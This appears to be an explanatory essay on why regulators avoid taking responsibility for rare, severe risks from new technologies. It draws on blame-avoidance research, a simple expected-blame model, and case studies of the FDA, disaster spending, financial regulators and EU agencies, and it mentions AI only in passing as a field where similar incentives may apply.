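# How regulators avoid owning rare, severe risks from new technology

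## What a regulator's mandate is and how blame reaches it

A regulator is a public body that makes and enforces rules for some activity, such as selling medicines, flying aircraft or marking school examinations. Most of its work concerns harms that happen often enough to be counted. New technologies sometimes bring risks that will probably not materialise in any given year but would be severe if they did, and people would then want someone to answer for the harm. Officials who see such a risk coming have to decide whether it belongs to their agency. An agency owns a risk if the public expects it to prevent the harm and to answer for it if it happens. If every agency decides that the risk belongs elsewhere, it becomes an orphan risk, a serious danger that no public body has accepted or been given.

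Political scientists study such decisions as a form of blame avoidance, which is what officials and politicians do to reduce the blame they would receive, whether or not they also reduce the harm. Much of this research concerns welfare cuts and failures in public services rather than technology. The same incentives may apply to artificial intelligence, where the feared harms include deliberate misuse and AI systems acting outside anyone's control.

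### Where a mandate comes from

A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that a public body has by law and by its own reading of that law. Legislators name what they want regulated, give an agency powers over it (to license, inspect or fine) and sometimes add duties that the agency may not refuse. Ministers then set priorities, and in some systems they can issue formal directions. Limited funding can make a mandate smaller in practice than on paper, as when an agency has legal power over ten thousand sites but money for only forty inspectors. Terms such as "drug", "vehicle" or "unreasonable risk" are imprecise, and the agency's own lawyers are usually the first to decide whether they cover a particular case. Courts and legislators may correct those decisions, often years later.

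A mandate is hardest to interpret when the technology is new, because legislators base their categories on things they already know. The first electronic cigarettes contained nicotine but no tobacco leaf. People inhaled from them, as they do from some medical devices, and charged them like household gadgets. An official reading the statutes in good faith could have called them a medicine, a tobacco product or an ordinary consumer good, and each classification would have meant different rules and perhaps a different regulator. Even when a product fits an existing category, the harm it causes may fall outside the agency's mandate. For example, an agency may have full authority over how a company makes a device but none over what a malicious buyer does with it.

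A change in a mandate can change what people can blame officials for, even when the danger stays the same. *Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) describes a British example from outside technology. Before the late 1990s, the state had no obligation to collect systematic information on where child sex offenders lived after their release. The Sex Offenders Act of 1997 required the police to record their names and addresses. If someone on the register then committed a new offence, journalists could ask what officials had done with the information, and the offence could look like the officials' failure. Hood and Rothstein concluded that the duty had potentially raised the "blamability" of the police, the probation service and the welfare bureaucracies.

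### What blame is and who assigns it

People blame a person or body only when they perceive a harm as avoidable and that person or body as responsible for it. *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) uses these two conditions to classify how officeholders respond when under attack. Officeholders can deny that there is a problem, in which case no question of blame arises, or admit the problem but deny responsibility for it. The philosopher J. L. Austin made much the same distinction between justifications and excuses. Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but disputes their responsibility.

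Since both components are perceptions, the amount of blame need not follow the amount of harm. Hood and colleagues compared two failures in British school-leaving examinations. In Scotland in 2000, missing or incomplete data affected 16,748 of about 147,000 candidates. In England in 2002, the heads of the examination boards were accused of moving grade boundaries too far, and 1,945 candidates received better overall grades after re-grading. The English failure was much smaller by that count. Yet the chief executive of the examinations authority lost his job over the Scottish failure, while in England the regulator's chair left in September and the Education Secretary, Estelle Morris, resigned in October. The Prime Minister's son was in the English year group. Two cases cannot establish a rule, and a minister may resign for several reasons at once, but these cases suggest that the number of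 victims may not predict the amount of blame.

Victims are often the first to assign blame. In Scotland, anxious students and their parents alerted the news media to the missing results, and within four weeks of results day, two committees of the Scottish Parliament had announced inquiries. Legislatures also assign blame routinely. In Britain, the National Audit Office, with a staff of about 800, examines whether government bodies have spent money well, and the Public Accounts Committee of the House of Commons questions the officials concerned. Elston, Cooper and Bilous (2025), in *Blame games, problem denial, and relational distance*, coded 1,472 responses by government bodies to 235 of the committee's inquiries. The bodies at the centre of government rejected more of the criticism than ordinary ministries did, while subordinate agencies behaved much like the ministries above them. Transcripts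 of the hearings suggested that this was because committee members regarded the finance ministry as something of an ally and gave it more room to disagree.

A company may sue a regulator for exceeding its powers, an injured person may sue it for neglecting a duty, and a court can find against it in either case. A cautious agency lawyer therefore has reason to worry however the mandate is read.

Other public bodies assign blame too. In *Multilevel blame games*, Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl (2019) describe how Louisiana's state authorities and the federal government blamed each other for the poor response to Hurricane Katrina. In their model, when several bodies help make a policy, outsiders struggle to tell who decided what, so blame tends to settle on whoever carries the policy out, and that body's attempts to pass it on are unconvincing. The model explained the pattern of accusations in three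 disputes over European migration policy better than either of the simpler theories it combines. Regulators are usually the ones carrying a policy out. The model also holds that officials are freest to blame others when a policy needs no active implementation, and a risk that nobody has begun to regulate seems to leave them in a similar position.

Some risks attract very little of this attention. Hood and Rothstein studied six British systems of risk regulation and found that only three had come under strong pressure to open their workings to outsiders. The system for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps naturally into houses, was among those that had not.

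### Why officials may fear blame more than they want credit

The central argument on this subject comes from the American political scientist Kent Weaver, who held in 1986 that politicians often care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. The argument rests on negativity bias, people's tendency to respond more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. If voters react this way, the sponsor of a policy that does as much good as harm will lose support, and so may the sponsor of one that does somewhat more good than harm. Politicians who understand this will keep awkward subjects off the agenda, pass decisions to others, look for scapegoats, and give up discretion even where using it could have won them praise. Weaver called one version of giving up discretion "automatic government". If a formula raises welfare payments in line with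 prices, for example, no minister has to decide each year how much they should rise.

Weaver wrote about politicians, but his argument also applies to the heads of regulatory agencies, who seldom face voters but have reputations to protect. In their summary of the current theory, Elston and colleagues treat both politicians and bureaucrats as averse to reputational risk. When an outcome is moderately uncertain, they will give up a chance of later credit to protect themselves against blame. Journalists report more bad news than good, and parliaments and auditors publicise failures more than achievements. To negativity bias, Elston and colleagues add hindsight bias, which makes an error look more avoidable after the event than before. Hindsight bias matters particularly for rare events, because after a disaster an official appears to have ignored a warning that was, at the time, one of hundreds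 in their inbox.

There is evidence against the simple theory that blame reliably costs votes. Wenzelburger (2014), in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk*, noted that voters do not seem to punish governments systematically for cutting the welfare state, although such cuts had been the textbook example of a policy too politically dangerous to attempt. This is weaker evidence against the claim that officeholders fear blame, because people can act on a danger that they overestimate. Experiments by Miller and Reeves, in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, found that citizens thought better of a leader who accepted responsibility for a crisis than of one who deflected it, in both invented and real-world examples. If that is right, much blame-shifting is bad tactics. But the experiments concern political executives after a crisis has begun, and Miller and Reeves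 add that executives generally do better to avoid crises altogether. That second finding may matter more for the head of an agency who is deciding whether to take on a risk.

### Three families of strategy

In *The Blame Game*, Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, sorts methods of blame avoidance into three families. One of the three, presentational strategies, tries to change what people think about the harm or who caused it. In September 2002, for example, the new chief executive of England's examinations regulator reported that only 979 candidates at the board under suspicion, or 0.5 per cent, had the troubling pattern of grades. Such a statement makes a problem look smaller, even when it is accurate.

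Hood's "agency strategies" for avoiding blame concern who is formally responsible. "Agency" here refers to who acts, and ministers use these strategies as readily as agencies do. For example, the British bodies that managed released sex offenders began to work more closely together, and by sharing responsibility they limited the blame that any one of them could attract after a tragedy. A regulator that assigns a product to a neighbouring regulator's jurisdiction is using the same kind of strategy if it does so to avoid blame.

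Officials using policy strategies avoid blame by choosing rules and routines that leave them little discretion or draw the least criticism. The same British bodies adopted written checklists for assessing offenders, and many of the officials Hood and Rothstein interviewed said these gave them a procedural defence if someone on the register offended again. Officials may also keep the most thankless and failure-prone subjects off the agenda entirely, which Hood calls "abstinence".

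The families differ in timing: officials can use presentation before or after something goes wrong, but as Hood and colleagues point out, a division of responsibility or a protective procedure has to be in place beforehand to deflect blame. Once the newspapers have the story, presentation is nearly all that remains, and it may not achieve much. Hood and colleagues followed about 100 days of press coverage of the two examination failures and estimated how each type of response affected the next day's level of blame. Their results led them to question the usual claims about how powerful presentation is. Within two to three weeks, ministers in both cases had retreated to fully admitting the problem and their own responsibility. An official who expects the same treatment has good reason to settle questions of responsibility while the harm is still hypothetical, which is also when an agency decides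 how far its mandate extends.

None of this shows what a particular official was thinking. In *The Blame Game*, a review with the same title as Hood's book, Boerbaitz objected that an advisory board or a delegation of powers may exist because it makes the organisation work better, and that an observer who infers motive from consequences is speculating. The objection is strong, particularly for regulators, who may keep a narrow mandate because of legal limits, scarce resources, political direction or industry influence. According to Boerbaitz, Hood replied that the choice between the two motives can be false, since a single reorganisation may both deflect future blame and improve performance. For example, the British officials who shared responsibility for released offenders also shared information they had previously kept to themselves.

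Hood argues in *The Blame Game* that blame can also help to pin down responsibility. When two bodies accuse each other in public, each has to explain what it thought its job was, and outsiders may learn for the first time that neither thought it was responsible for the task. Legislators can then assign it. For rare and severe risks, though, this clarification usually comes after the harm.

### Claim, decline, defer or proceduralize

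An agency facing a new risk at the edge of its mandate can respond in four broad ways. One is to claim the risk by stating publicly that the product, activity or harm lies within its powers. Agencies often make such turf claims against a rival that wants the same authority. The agency gains authority, and perhaps staff and money, but it also becomes the obvious body to blame.

A regulator can decline to take on a matter, typically through a jurisdictional disclaimer, a public statement that the matter is outside its legal powers or the scope of its rules. A disclaimer affects perceived responsibility, the second component of blame, but not the harm itself. It may also be legally correct.

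Deferral is less final. The agency leaves the risk to another body, or waits for that body to act first, but keeps whatever powers it has in reserve. This can be sensible when the other body knows more, though it can also leave two agencies waiting for each other.

An agency that proceduralizes takes on part of a problem and responds by following documented steps, which officials can defend afterwards whatever effect the steps had on the harm. It accepts responsibility for following the process but takes less responsibility for the outcome.

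Agencies can combine these responses, and one agency's choice can affect another's position. After 1997 the British police could no longer decline to keep track of released sex offenders, because the statute required it. A few local councils, which had more freedom, refused to provide public housing for them. Police and probation officials tended to assess each offender's risk cautiously, partly to protect themselves, and this placed a heavier burden on some councils and housing organisations.

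## Why a rare, severe risk is costly for an agency to own

A simple model can show how an agency head who cares about blame might choose between claiming a new risk and declining it. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

### A model of the choice

Let B be the yearly value to the agency of holding the remit, including extra budget, staff and any credit for preventing harm. Let C be the effort that the remit demands. The yearly chance of a disaster is p1 if the agency claims the risk and p0 if it declines. When a disaster happens, the agency bears blame L1 if it owned the risk and L0 if it did not. On average, then, claiming is worth B − C − p1·L1 to the agency and declining is worth −p0·L0. The agency does better by claiming only if

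B − C > p1·L1 − p0·L0

The left side is what the agency gains from the remit each year, and the right side is the extra blame it can expect as owner.

Suppose that B is 5 and C is 3, so the remit is worth 2. The chance of disaster is 1 per cent if the agency declines the remit and 0.8 per cent if it claims it, so claiming would prevent one disaster in five. After a disaster, the public would direct 500 units of blame at an agency that had claimed the remit but only 100 at one that had declined it. Expected blame is therefore 4 if the agency claims and 1 if it declines. The extra 3 units of expected blame outweigh the benefit of 2, so the agency declines.

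Now suppose the public would blame a bystander more harshly, so that L0 is 300. Expected blame from declining rises to 3, the right side of the inequality falls to 1, and the agency claims the risk. The decision changes once L0 passes 200, even though the technology's danger and the agency's competence stay the same. With L0 at 100, the agency would claim the risk only if it could push the chance of disaster below 0.6 per cent, so an agency that can reduce a risk only modestly has more reason to leave it alone.

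Society can gain from the claim in both cases. If a disaster would cost the public 10,000 units, reducing its probability by 0.2 percentage points is worth 20 units a year. *Power to the People or to the Professionals* (2011), Melnick's review of two books on American regulators, points out that governments bear only a tiny fraction of the cost of regulation, so the calculation should include what companies spend on compliance. If they spend 7 and the agency spends 3, society gains 10 units whether L0 is 100 or 300. If companies had to spend more than 17, society would be better off if the agency declined. The gap between the agency's interest and the public's may widen as the potential disaster gets worse, because a minister can dismiss an official only once. A disaster ten times as costly would raise society's gain from the claim to 190 but might hardly change L1.

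The model covers only one agency. When several agencies could take responsibility for the same risk, the blame an agency faces for declining depends on what the others do, and each may wait for another to act.

### Why a low probability is not enough

A problem with this argument is that rarity alone lowers the expected blame from owning a risk, so it cannot explain why an agency would avoid one. If both probabilities are ten times smaller, at 0.08 and 0.1 per cent, expected blame falls to 0.4 for the owner and 0.1 for the bystander. Ownership then adds only 0.3 to expected blame, well below the benefit of 2, so the agency should claim the risk gladly. It would collect the budget every year and probably never face the disaster. An agency head who served for four years would have about a 1 in 300 chance of seeing it happen.

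To restore the original result, at least one other assumption has to change. B may be barely larger than C if nobody gives the agency credit for disasters that do not happen. C may also be larger because claiming causes immediate trouble, such as complaints from companies. In this example, either change would have to bring B − C below 0.3. Otherwise, officials would have to give blame about seven times the weight its probability justifies. There is some evidence for each of these assumptions, but little of it comes from regulators deciding whether to take on a new risk.

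### How much credit prevention earns

The best-known evidence on political credit comes from research on American voters and natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the results of five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, in about 3,100 US counties. They separated relief, mostly direct payments such as compensation for lost crops, from preparedness, which included flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election year. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

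Yet the preparedness spending seems to have worked. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar reduced damage by about $7 within a single election cycle and by about $15 in the long run, after discounting. These are averages over past projects, so the next one might achieve less. But between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

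Voters may reward relief but not preparedness partly because they value money paid to them personally. Relief payments to individuals won votes, while relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris did not. Healy and Malhotra could not reliably make the same comparison for preparedness, because only 0.4 per cent of that spending went to individuals. They found little sign that voters were crediting the wrong president, since preparedness projects that began and ended within one term earned no votes either. Larger projects did no better than small ones. They also suggested, but did not test, that voters fail to reward preparation because they cannot observe how bad a disaster would have been without it. This explanation seems particularly relevant to rare risks.

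These results apply to agency heads mainly through the politicians who set their budgets. But officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) described a similar pressure in interviews with Healy and Malhotra. They said the emphasis on relief had grown partly because critics of the government's response to the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had focused on failures to help victims afterwards. Storms and floods are also fairly common. In 95 per cent of the county records, at least one event had caused $50,000 or more of damage in the three years before the election. If voters with that much experience of disasters don't reward preparation, they may be even less likely to reward preventing something they have never seen, although this is an extrapolation.

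Prevention does sometimes win support. In the late 1990s FEMA gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million under Project Impact, which involved local businesses and community leaders in preparing for disasters. The Democrats, the president's party, did 1.9 percentage points better between 1996 and 2000 in the counties that took part than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra warned that other differences between the counties could explain this. A disaster elsewhere can also build support. Experts had warned for some time about floods in California's Central Valley, but voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control only in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans.

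Other research suggests that the lack of credit for prevention depends partly on what people know or assume. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), a university summary of a study by Bechtel and Mannino, attributes opposition to preparedness spending to poor information about its advantages rather than inexperience with disasters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief based on work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that legislators underestimate how much voters care about preparedness. If so, prevention might earn more credit than Healy and Malhotra's results imply. But officials act on the credit they expect, and those who also underestimate voters' concern will still see little value in taking responsibility for such a risk.

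### Complaints that arrive before any disaster

Companies often object to regulation as soon as an agency proposes it, while the people it would protect may not yet know that they are at risk. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) examined how this imbalance affects the state commissions that regulate American electricity companies. A commission can open a formal review to reduce what a company charges, and should do so when the company's costs have fallen. The company knows its costs, but the commissioners can only estimate them. The company has every reason to publicise a review opened by mistake, but if the commissioners mistakenly leave prices alone, it keeps the money and says nothing.

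In Leaver's model, commissioners want to make good decisions but also want future employers and professional colleagues to think them competent. The more able ones follow their estimates, but the less able ones sometimes choose leniency against theirs because they know a tough decision may expose their lack of ability. Commissioners with short terms will be looking for another job sooner, so they should feel this pressure more. The model therefore predicts that commissions with longer terms will open more reviews when costs are falling. A bribery theory predicts the opposite, because longer terms give companies more time to build corrupt relationships.

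Leaver tested the two predictions on 99 companies in 39 states between 1982 and 1990. For companies whose costs had fallen most sharply, a review was about 12 percentage points more likely when commissioners served six-year terms instead of five-year terms. There was no difference for companies whose costs had risen most. Household bills were also slightly lower where terms were longer, by about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour for each additional year.

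These results count against the bribery theory, but they do not prove that commissioners were avoiding criticism. Commissioners who serve longer also gain experience, and they might open more reviews for that reason alone. Leaver's best reply is that reviews dropped as soon as states shortened their commissioners' terms, before the commissioners could have lost any experience. The records also do not consistently show whether the commission or the company asked for a review.

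Declining a new risk resembles leaving prices alone. The companies that would have had to comply will not complain, and the public may never learn that the agency had a choice. The effort C in the model should therefore include the unpleasantness of early criticism, which an agency that takes on the risk can expect even if the disaster is very unlikely. However, Leaver's evidence comes from routine price decisions, and complaints may be less one-sided where informed groups are ready to object to leniency.

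### Blame that ignores the odds

*A policy maker's dilemma* (McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther, 2011) reports several experiments suggesting that officials would not escape blame for a disaster by pointing out how unlikely it had been. In one, 111 Princeton students rated how much they would blame the government for failing to stop various terrorist attacks and, in a separate questionnaire, how likely the attacks were. They rated truck bombs as more likely than attacks with hijacked aircraft (4.70 against 3.69 on a scale from 0 to 10), but assigned more blame for the aircraft attacks (3.50 against 2.90 on a scale from 0 to 6). Students who read that an attack would kill 300 people assigned no more blame than those who read that it would kill 50.

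A later experiment tested whether information about probability would change people's judgments. It involved 180 adults and twelve imagined attacks, and some participants saw a ranking of the attacks by likelihood that they believed came from experts. These participants wanted the government to give higher budget priority to the likelier attacks, but their judgments of blame did not change. The groups were small, with about 18 people making each kind of judgment, and the effect on budgets was only just statistically significant.

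This suggests that L1 does not shrink when a disaster was improbable. But it does not explain why an official would avoid owning a rare risk. The model already assumed a fixed L1, and multiplying it by a tiny probability still gives a small expected loss. An official who declines the risk for fear of blame must be overweighting that blame beforehand.

The evidence for that is indirect. McGraw and colleagues also surveyed members of a society of decision analysts, who are trained to weigh outcomes by their probability. Among those who rated blame, budget priorities had an average correlation of 0.63 with their own blame ratings. Among those who rated likelihood, the correlation between likelihood and budget priorities was only 0.23. If these experts neglected probability when nothing prompted them to consider it, government officials may do so too. But the researchers did not survey policymakers,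 and another of their experiments suggested that blame and budget priorities were correlated mainly because both followed the severity of the attack. The analysts may have wanted to prevent the worst attacks without thinking about blame.

Giving too much weight to blame could also affect an agency quite differently depending on whether it already owns the risk. The US Department of Homeland Security, whose budget these participants were considering, cannot plausibly say that terrorism is someone else's job. If it fears blame too much, it will probably spend too much on preventing the most upsetting attacks. An agency that does not yet own a risk has the easier option of declining responsibility for it.

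Although people sometimes overreact to rare dangers, Kunreuther (2009) noted in *Commentary on Terrorism and Risk Communication* that they also ignore low-probability risks and become complacent about events that have not recurred. An official who treats a small probability as zero expects no blame, but also sees no point in working on prevention. The risk may then go unowned through inattention, which from the outside would look much like blame avoidance.

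Managing a risk well may make a disaster less likely without doing much to reduce the blame an agency faces if one happens anyway. *Regulatory Crisis* (Hutter and Lloyd-Bostock, 2017) compared five prominent cases and argued that a regulator can face a crisis after a disaster even if it did not fail to manage the risk.

### Visible and invisible errors at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines, and it can make two kinds of mistake. If it approves a harmful drug, doctors can often identify the injured patients, and journalists can ask who approved it. If it delays a good drug, some patients who might have recovered will suffer or die, but their families may never know that a treatment was awaiting approval. An official who worried about reputation would therefore fear approving a harmful drug more than delaying a good one, even if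 both mistakes did equal harm.

In *Reputation and Power*, his 2010 history of the FDA, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that successful administrators know a reputation is slow to build and quick to damage. In a passage that Melnick quotes, he describes the caution of many agencies as "aversion to reputational damage". An agency can also give other organisations more reason to fear approving a harmful project than blocking a valuable one. The FDA relied on about 5,000 review boards at universities and other institutions to check proposed experiments on human subjects, and it could disqualify a board that displeased it. It encouraged the boards to be strict by examining only their approvals and never their refusals, so a board had nothing to fear from the FDA if it blocked a valuable experiment.

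These incentives can change when people see the harm caused by delay or prevented by caution. In the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, patients with a fatal disease could point to the experimental drugs they were waiting for. The FDA faced unprecedented condemnation for delay and relaxed its usual approach for terminally ill patients. In an earlier case, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had held up the American application for thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe and elsewhere. She became an international celebrity after congressional staff gave the story to a newspaper. The injured children abroad showed Americans what her caution had spared them, whereas voters usually cannot see the damage that a flood defence prevents.

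Concern for reputation could also make the FDA less strict about drugs it had already approved. Its reviewers had staked their own standing on those approvals and were reluctant to admit a mistake. When studies linked the arthritis drug Vioxx to heart attacks, the agency responded cautiously. Carpenter also points to professional habits. Clinical pharmacologists dominated the FDA, and they trusted controlled trials more than the observational data that epidemiologists used to monitor drugs already on the market.

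### Why an agency may not want to grow

The FDA's history also counts against the claim that owning severe risks hurts an agency. The FDA sought responsibility for dangerous drugs and became very powerful as a result, probably in part because it can keep a drug off the market. An agency with that power can considerably reduce the chance of disaster and make companies produce most of the evidence. Owning a risk is much less attractive to an agency that would have to regulate a technology already in use.

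Agencies may also avoid a new remit to protect their autonomy. In one influential theory, which Leaver traces to William Niskanen, bureaucrats pursue bigger budgets or an easier life. If budgets were all that mattered, B would be positive for almost any new remit. But James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency executives often value autonomy more than size. They want a task that is clearly theirs, with few rivals and few political constraints. They therefore fight to keep their core work but tend to avoid tasks that differ greatly from it or would create divided or hostile constituencies. The FBI under J. Edgar Hoover, for example, was wary of taking on drug enforcement, which could have exposed its agents to corruption.

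A rare, severe risk from a new technology can threaten autonomy in several of these ways. The agency's specialists may not understand the technology, companies and worried citizens will want opposite things from the agency, and legislators will want to supervise its work. McGraw and colleagues cite a count of 108 congressional committees and subcommittees overseeing the Department of Homeland Security. For an executive who values independence, that much supervision could make B negative even if the budget grew. The agency would then decline the risk even if a disaster was so unlikely that the expected blame was negligible.

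Wilson's argument partly competes with blame avoidance as an explanation, because an executive may turn down an unfamiliar task to protect work that the agency does well. The argument also implies that a regulator may take on a risk it would otherwise have avoided if another agency is about to write rules for companies it already supervises, to keep that agency out. Moshe Maor's study of how the FDA responded to new technologies covers this possibility in more detail.

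## When agencies claim new technologies and when they stay out

Researchers have rarely tested whether agencies shape their mandates to avoid blame, and most of the evidence comes from case studies. One study examines four of the FDA's claims to new jurisdiction, and another compares two European agencies. Statistical studies of how regulators answer their critics include more observations, but each of the main ones covers a single agency. An agency's replies to critics also may not reflect its decisions about what to regulate.

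### Four claims by the FDA

In *Organizational reputation and jurisdictional claims*, Maor (2010) uses a model stated in words rather than equations to explain when regulators expand after a new technology appears. Maor argues that a regulator is most likely to announce that it has legal authority over a technology when its reputation is at stake. Two kinds of event make this likely. The regulator may receive new information about how serious the harm could be, or a rival regulator may try to formalize its own authority or fail to do so despite being officially required to.

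Maor traced the events that led the FDA to claim authority over gene therapy, complex diagnostic tests developed by laboratories, human tissue transplants, and human cloning. All four cases supported the model.

The FDA went as far as claiming authority over human cloning. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, and in January 1998 the American physicist Richard Seed said he planned to clone human beings. The FDA's acting commissioner, Michael Friedman, then said that cloning raised "serious health and safety issues" and that the agency would take legal action against anyone who tried it on humans without prior approval. On 10 February another FDA official wrote to Senator Edward Kennedy that the agency already had jurisdiction and was ready to exercise it. But Price (1998) pointed out in *Does the FDA Have Authority to Regulate Human Cloning?*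 that the FDA had not specified which provision of the law gave it this power.

Critics also complained that the FDA had ignored the proper procedure for asserting jurisdiction and was poorly suited to judge the ethics of cloning. Javitt and Hudson thought the agency could still make a plausible case for jurisdiction by treating cloning as a form of gene therapy, which it already had the main role in regulating. But its jurisdiction would then have to cover products that affect people not yet born. The FDA could easily have used that difficulty as a reason to stay out of human cloning, but it claimed jurisdiction anyway.

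The FDA only partly claimed laboratory-developed tests, which are diagnostic tests that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses itself. According to the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that doubts the FDA's authority here, the agency asserted for at least 30 years that its power over medical devices covered these tests. But it rarely used that power, citing "enforcement discretion". Another federal agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, regulated the tests under a 1988 law on laboratories.

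Simple blame avoidance does not explain this behaviour well. By claiming authority over the tests but seldom regulating them, the FDA exposed itself to blame without reducing the risk much. This makes more sense if it wanted to keep the option of regulating them later, or to prevent another agency from taking permanent authority over them. It may also have judged that most of the tests were safe enough to leave alone.

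### When doing nothing becomes the riskier choice

The model in the previous section helps explain why an agency might suddenly claim a technology it had left alone. New information about serious harm can end the public's leniency towards a bystander. Once an agency has received a warning, journalists can ask what it did in response, much as they could ask the British police about offenders on the register. The agency may also raise its estimate of how likely a disaster is. Both changes make inaction riskier for the agency's reputation.

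A rival that neglects its duty has a similar effect, because the public may expect the next most plausible agency to step in. But when a rival tries to formalize its authority, the FDA should be less likely to be blamed for a later disaster, so officials who cared only about blame would welcome the move. An agency that instead hurries to make its own claim is probably defending its territory and the autonomy that Wilson thought executives valued. Reputation in Maor's model therefore covers two motives, fear of blame and the desire to protect territory and autonomy.

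After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve's governors suddenly began to talk about consumer protection when they faced the creation of a separate consumer protection agency, according to Daniel Carpenter. The prospect of a rival may have prompted the change. Bach, Jugl and colleagues recount Carpenter's observation in *Regulatory agencies, reputational threats, and communicative responses*, but describe the evidence as anecdotal.

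More basically, it is hard to infer motive from Maor's triggers, because officials who cared only about patients would also act on news of serious harm or step in when another agency had failed to. Their response to a rival's attempt to gain authority is better evidence of motive, because the attempt may bring no new information about the danger. Even then, the FDA's staff may have believed that they would do the job better. The four cases also come from one agency with unusual powers and a strong reputation to protect, so a weaker regulator might respond to the same events by staying out.

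### What financial regulators leave unanswered

Maor, Gilad and Bloom (2013), in *Organizational reputation, regulatory talk, and strategic silence*, collected public opinions about Israel's banking regulator expressed between 1998 and mid-2009 and recorded whether and how it responded. The regulator tended to stay silent on subjects where it generally had a strong reputation and on subjects outside its jurisdiction. It was more likely to respond about core functions where its reputation was weaker and about areas where its reputation was still developing.

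Maor's later review, *Taking Stock*, classes silence as a passive form of blame avoidance, intended to keep attention away from the agency. An agency that announces that a danger is outside its powers invites people to ask who is responsible for it, a question it may never face if it stays silent.

Still, a regulator may ignore criticism about matters outside its remit simply because it has nothing useful to say about them. Maor also warns that agencies may be silent because of political pressure. The Israeli study showed how the regulator behaved inside and outside its jurisdiction, but did not test whether officials had set the limits of that jurisdiction to protect themselves.

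*Organizational Reputation, the Content of Public Allegations, and Regulatory Communication* (Gilad, Maor and Ben-Nun Bloom, 2015) examines how the same regulator reacted to public criticism from 1996 to 2012. It distinguishes between denying a problem, admitting it and not responding. The regulator tended to deny a problem when critics said that regulation was excessive. When critics said that regulation was too lenient, the regulator was more likely to acknowledge a problem but mostly blamed others for it.

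This pattern may be relevant to new technologies, because an agency that has left one unregulated will usually face complaints of leniency. If other agencies respond as the Israeli regulator did, they will tend to agree that the danger is serious and say that somebody else should deal with it. This is an extrapolation from banking, where the regulator already had a settled role and was defending its performance.

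Bach and colleagues tested similar ideas on BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, by studying how it responded to judgments reported in the news media. They distinguished several kinds of reputation, including reputations for achieving goals, following proper procedure, having the necessary expertise and behaving ethically. BaFin gave priority to criticism on matters that were central to its mission and on which its reputation was weak. This broadly agrees with the Israeli result, but it adds only one more agency of the same type.

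Some evidence comes from outside finance. Bach and colleagues describe a study by Rimkutė of how American and European regulators responded when critics accused them of underestimating the health risks of glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. A regulator with a strong reputation stayed almost silent, while those with less established reputations defended themselves publicly and stressed their technical expertise. A well-regarded agency might therefore be able to say little about a new danger for longer than a young one.

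### Police forces, border guards and shared work

Busuioc's *Friend or Foe?* examines why agencies guard their turf in some cases and cooperate in others. It compares Europol, the European Union's police agency, with Frontex, which coordinates control of the EU's external borders. Both work in fields that governments regard as closely tied to national sovereignty, and both depend on national authorities they cannot compel to help. Yet national border guards generally cooperated with Frontex, while national police forces were reluctant to share information with Europol.

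Busuioc established this difference mainly from earlier research and looked for its causes in documents and 21 interviews with EU and national officials. Five interviewees were current or former directors or deputy directors of the two agencies.

The interviews suggested that police officers earned their reputations by solving cases at home. They feared that Europol might use their information to solve a case and take the credit. When they needed help from abroad, they often preferred to contact colleagues directly. According to a 2008 House of Lords report that Busuioc cites, up to 80 per cent of bilateral exchanges between liaison offices took place outside Europol's formal systems. Some officers also worried that Europol might discover leads in several other countries, which could make a case they hoped to close too complicated to finish.

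Border guards had less to lose from cooperating. In a Frontex operation, officers from other countries came to help, but the host country remained in charge. The authorities also needed one another, because people who crossed a poorly controlled border in one country could travel on to another. In an external evaluation, 70 per cent of survey respondents rated Frontex's risk analysis positively or very positively. One national border official told Busuioc that reducing irregular migration would "reduce the number of times we make newspaper headlines".

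A proposal to give Frontex its own border guards partly tested this explanation. National officials who were content with the existing arrangement told Busuioc that the proposal faced strong opposition, and one predicted the same tensions that had developed with Europol. The field of work had not changed, so the opposition probably arose because Frontex would become a competitor. But only a few officials discussed the proposal, and they were predicting how their agencies would react.

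Wilson described agencies' reluctance to take on unfamiliar tasks, and Busuioc's theory also gives a reputational reason for it. Doing such tasks well adds little to an agency's reputation, while failure is a particular danger if the tasks are complex or attract a lot of attention. However, the police interviews mostly concern officers protecting credit for successes rather than escaping blame for failures. Among border guards, the wish to avoid bad headlines encouraged cooperation, because they were already responsible for the problem and could not protect themselves by leaving it alone.

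### Rival explanations

An agency may make the same public statement whether it fears blame or is responding to legal limits, scarce resources, political direction or industry influence. To tell these causes apart, a researcher has to look at what else the agency did.

#### The statute really is narrow

The laboratory tests show that a real legal limit can still be disputed for decades. The FDA issued a rule covering the tests on 6 May 2024. On 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas set the rule aside, holding that the tests were services and therefore not devices. Tribe and Clement (2015) had made the same argument in a white paper published by the laboratory industry's trade association. CSPI (2025), a consumer group, called the decision "riddled with factual errors".

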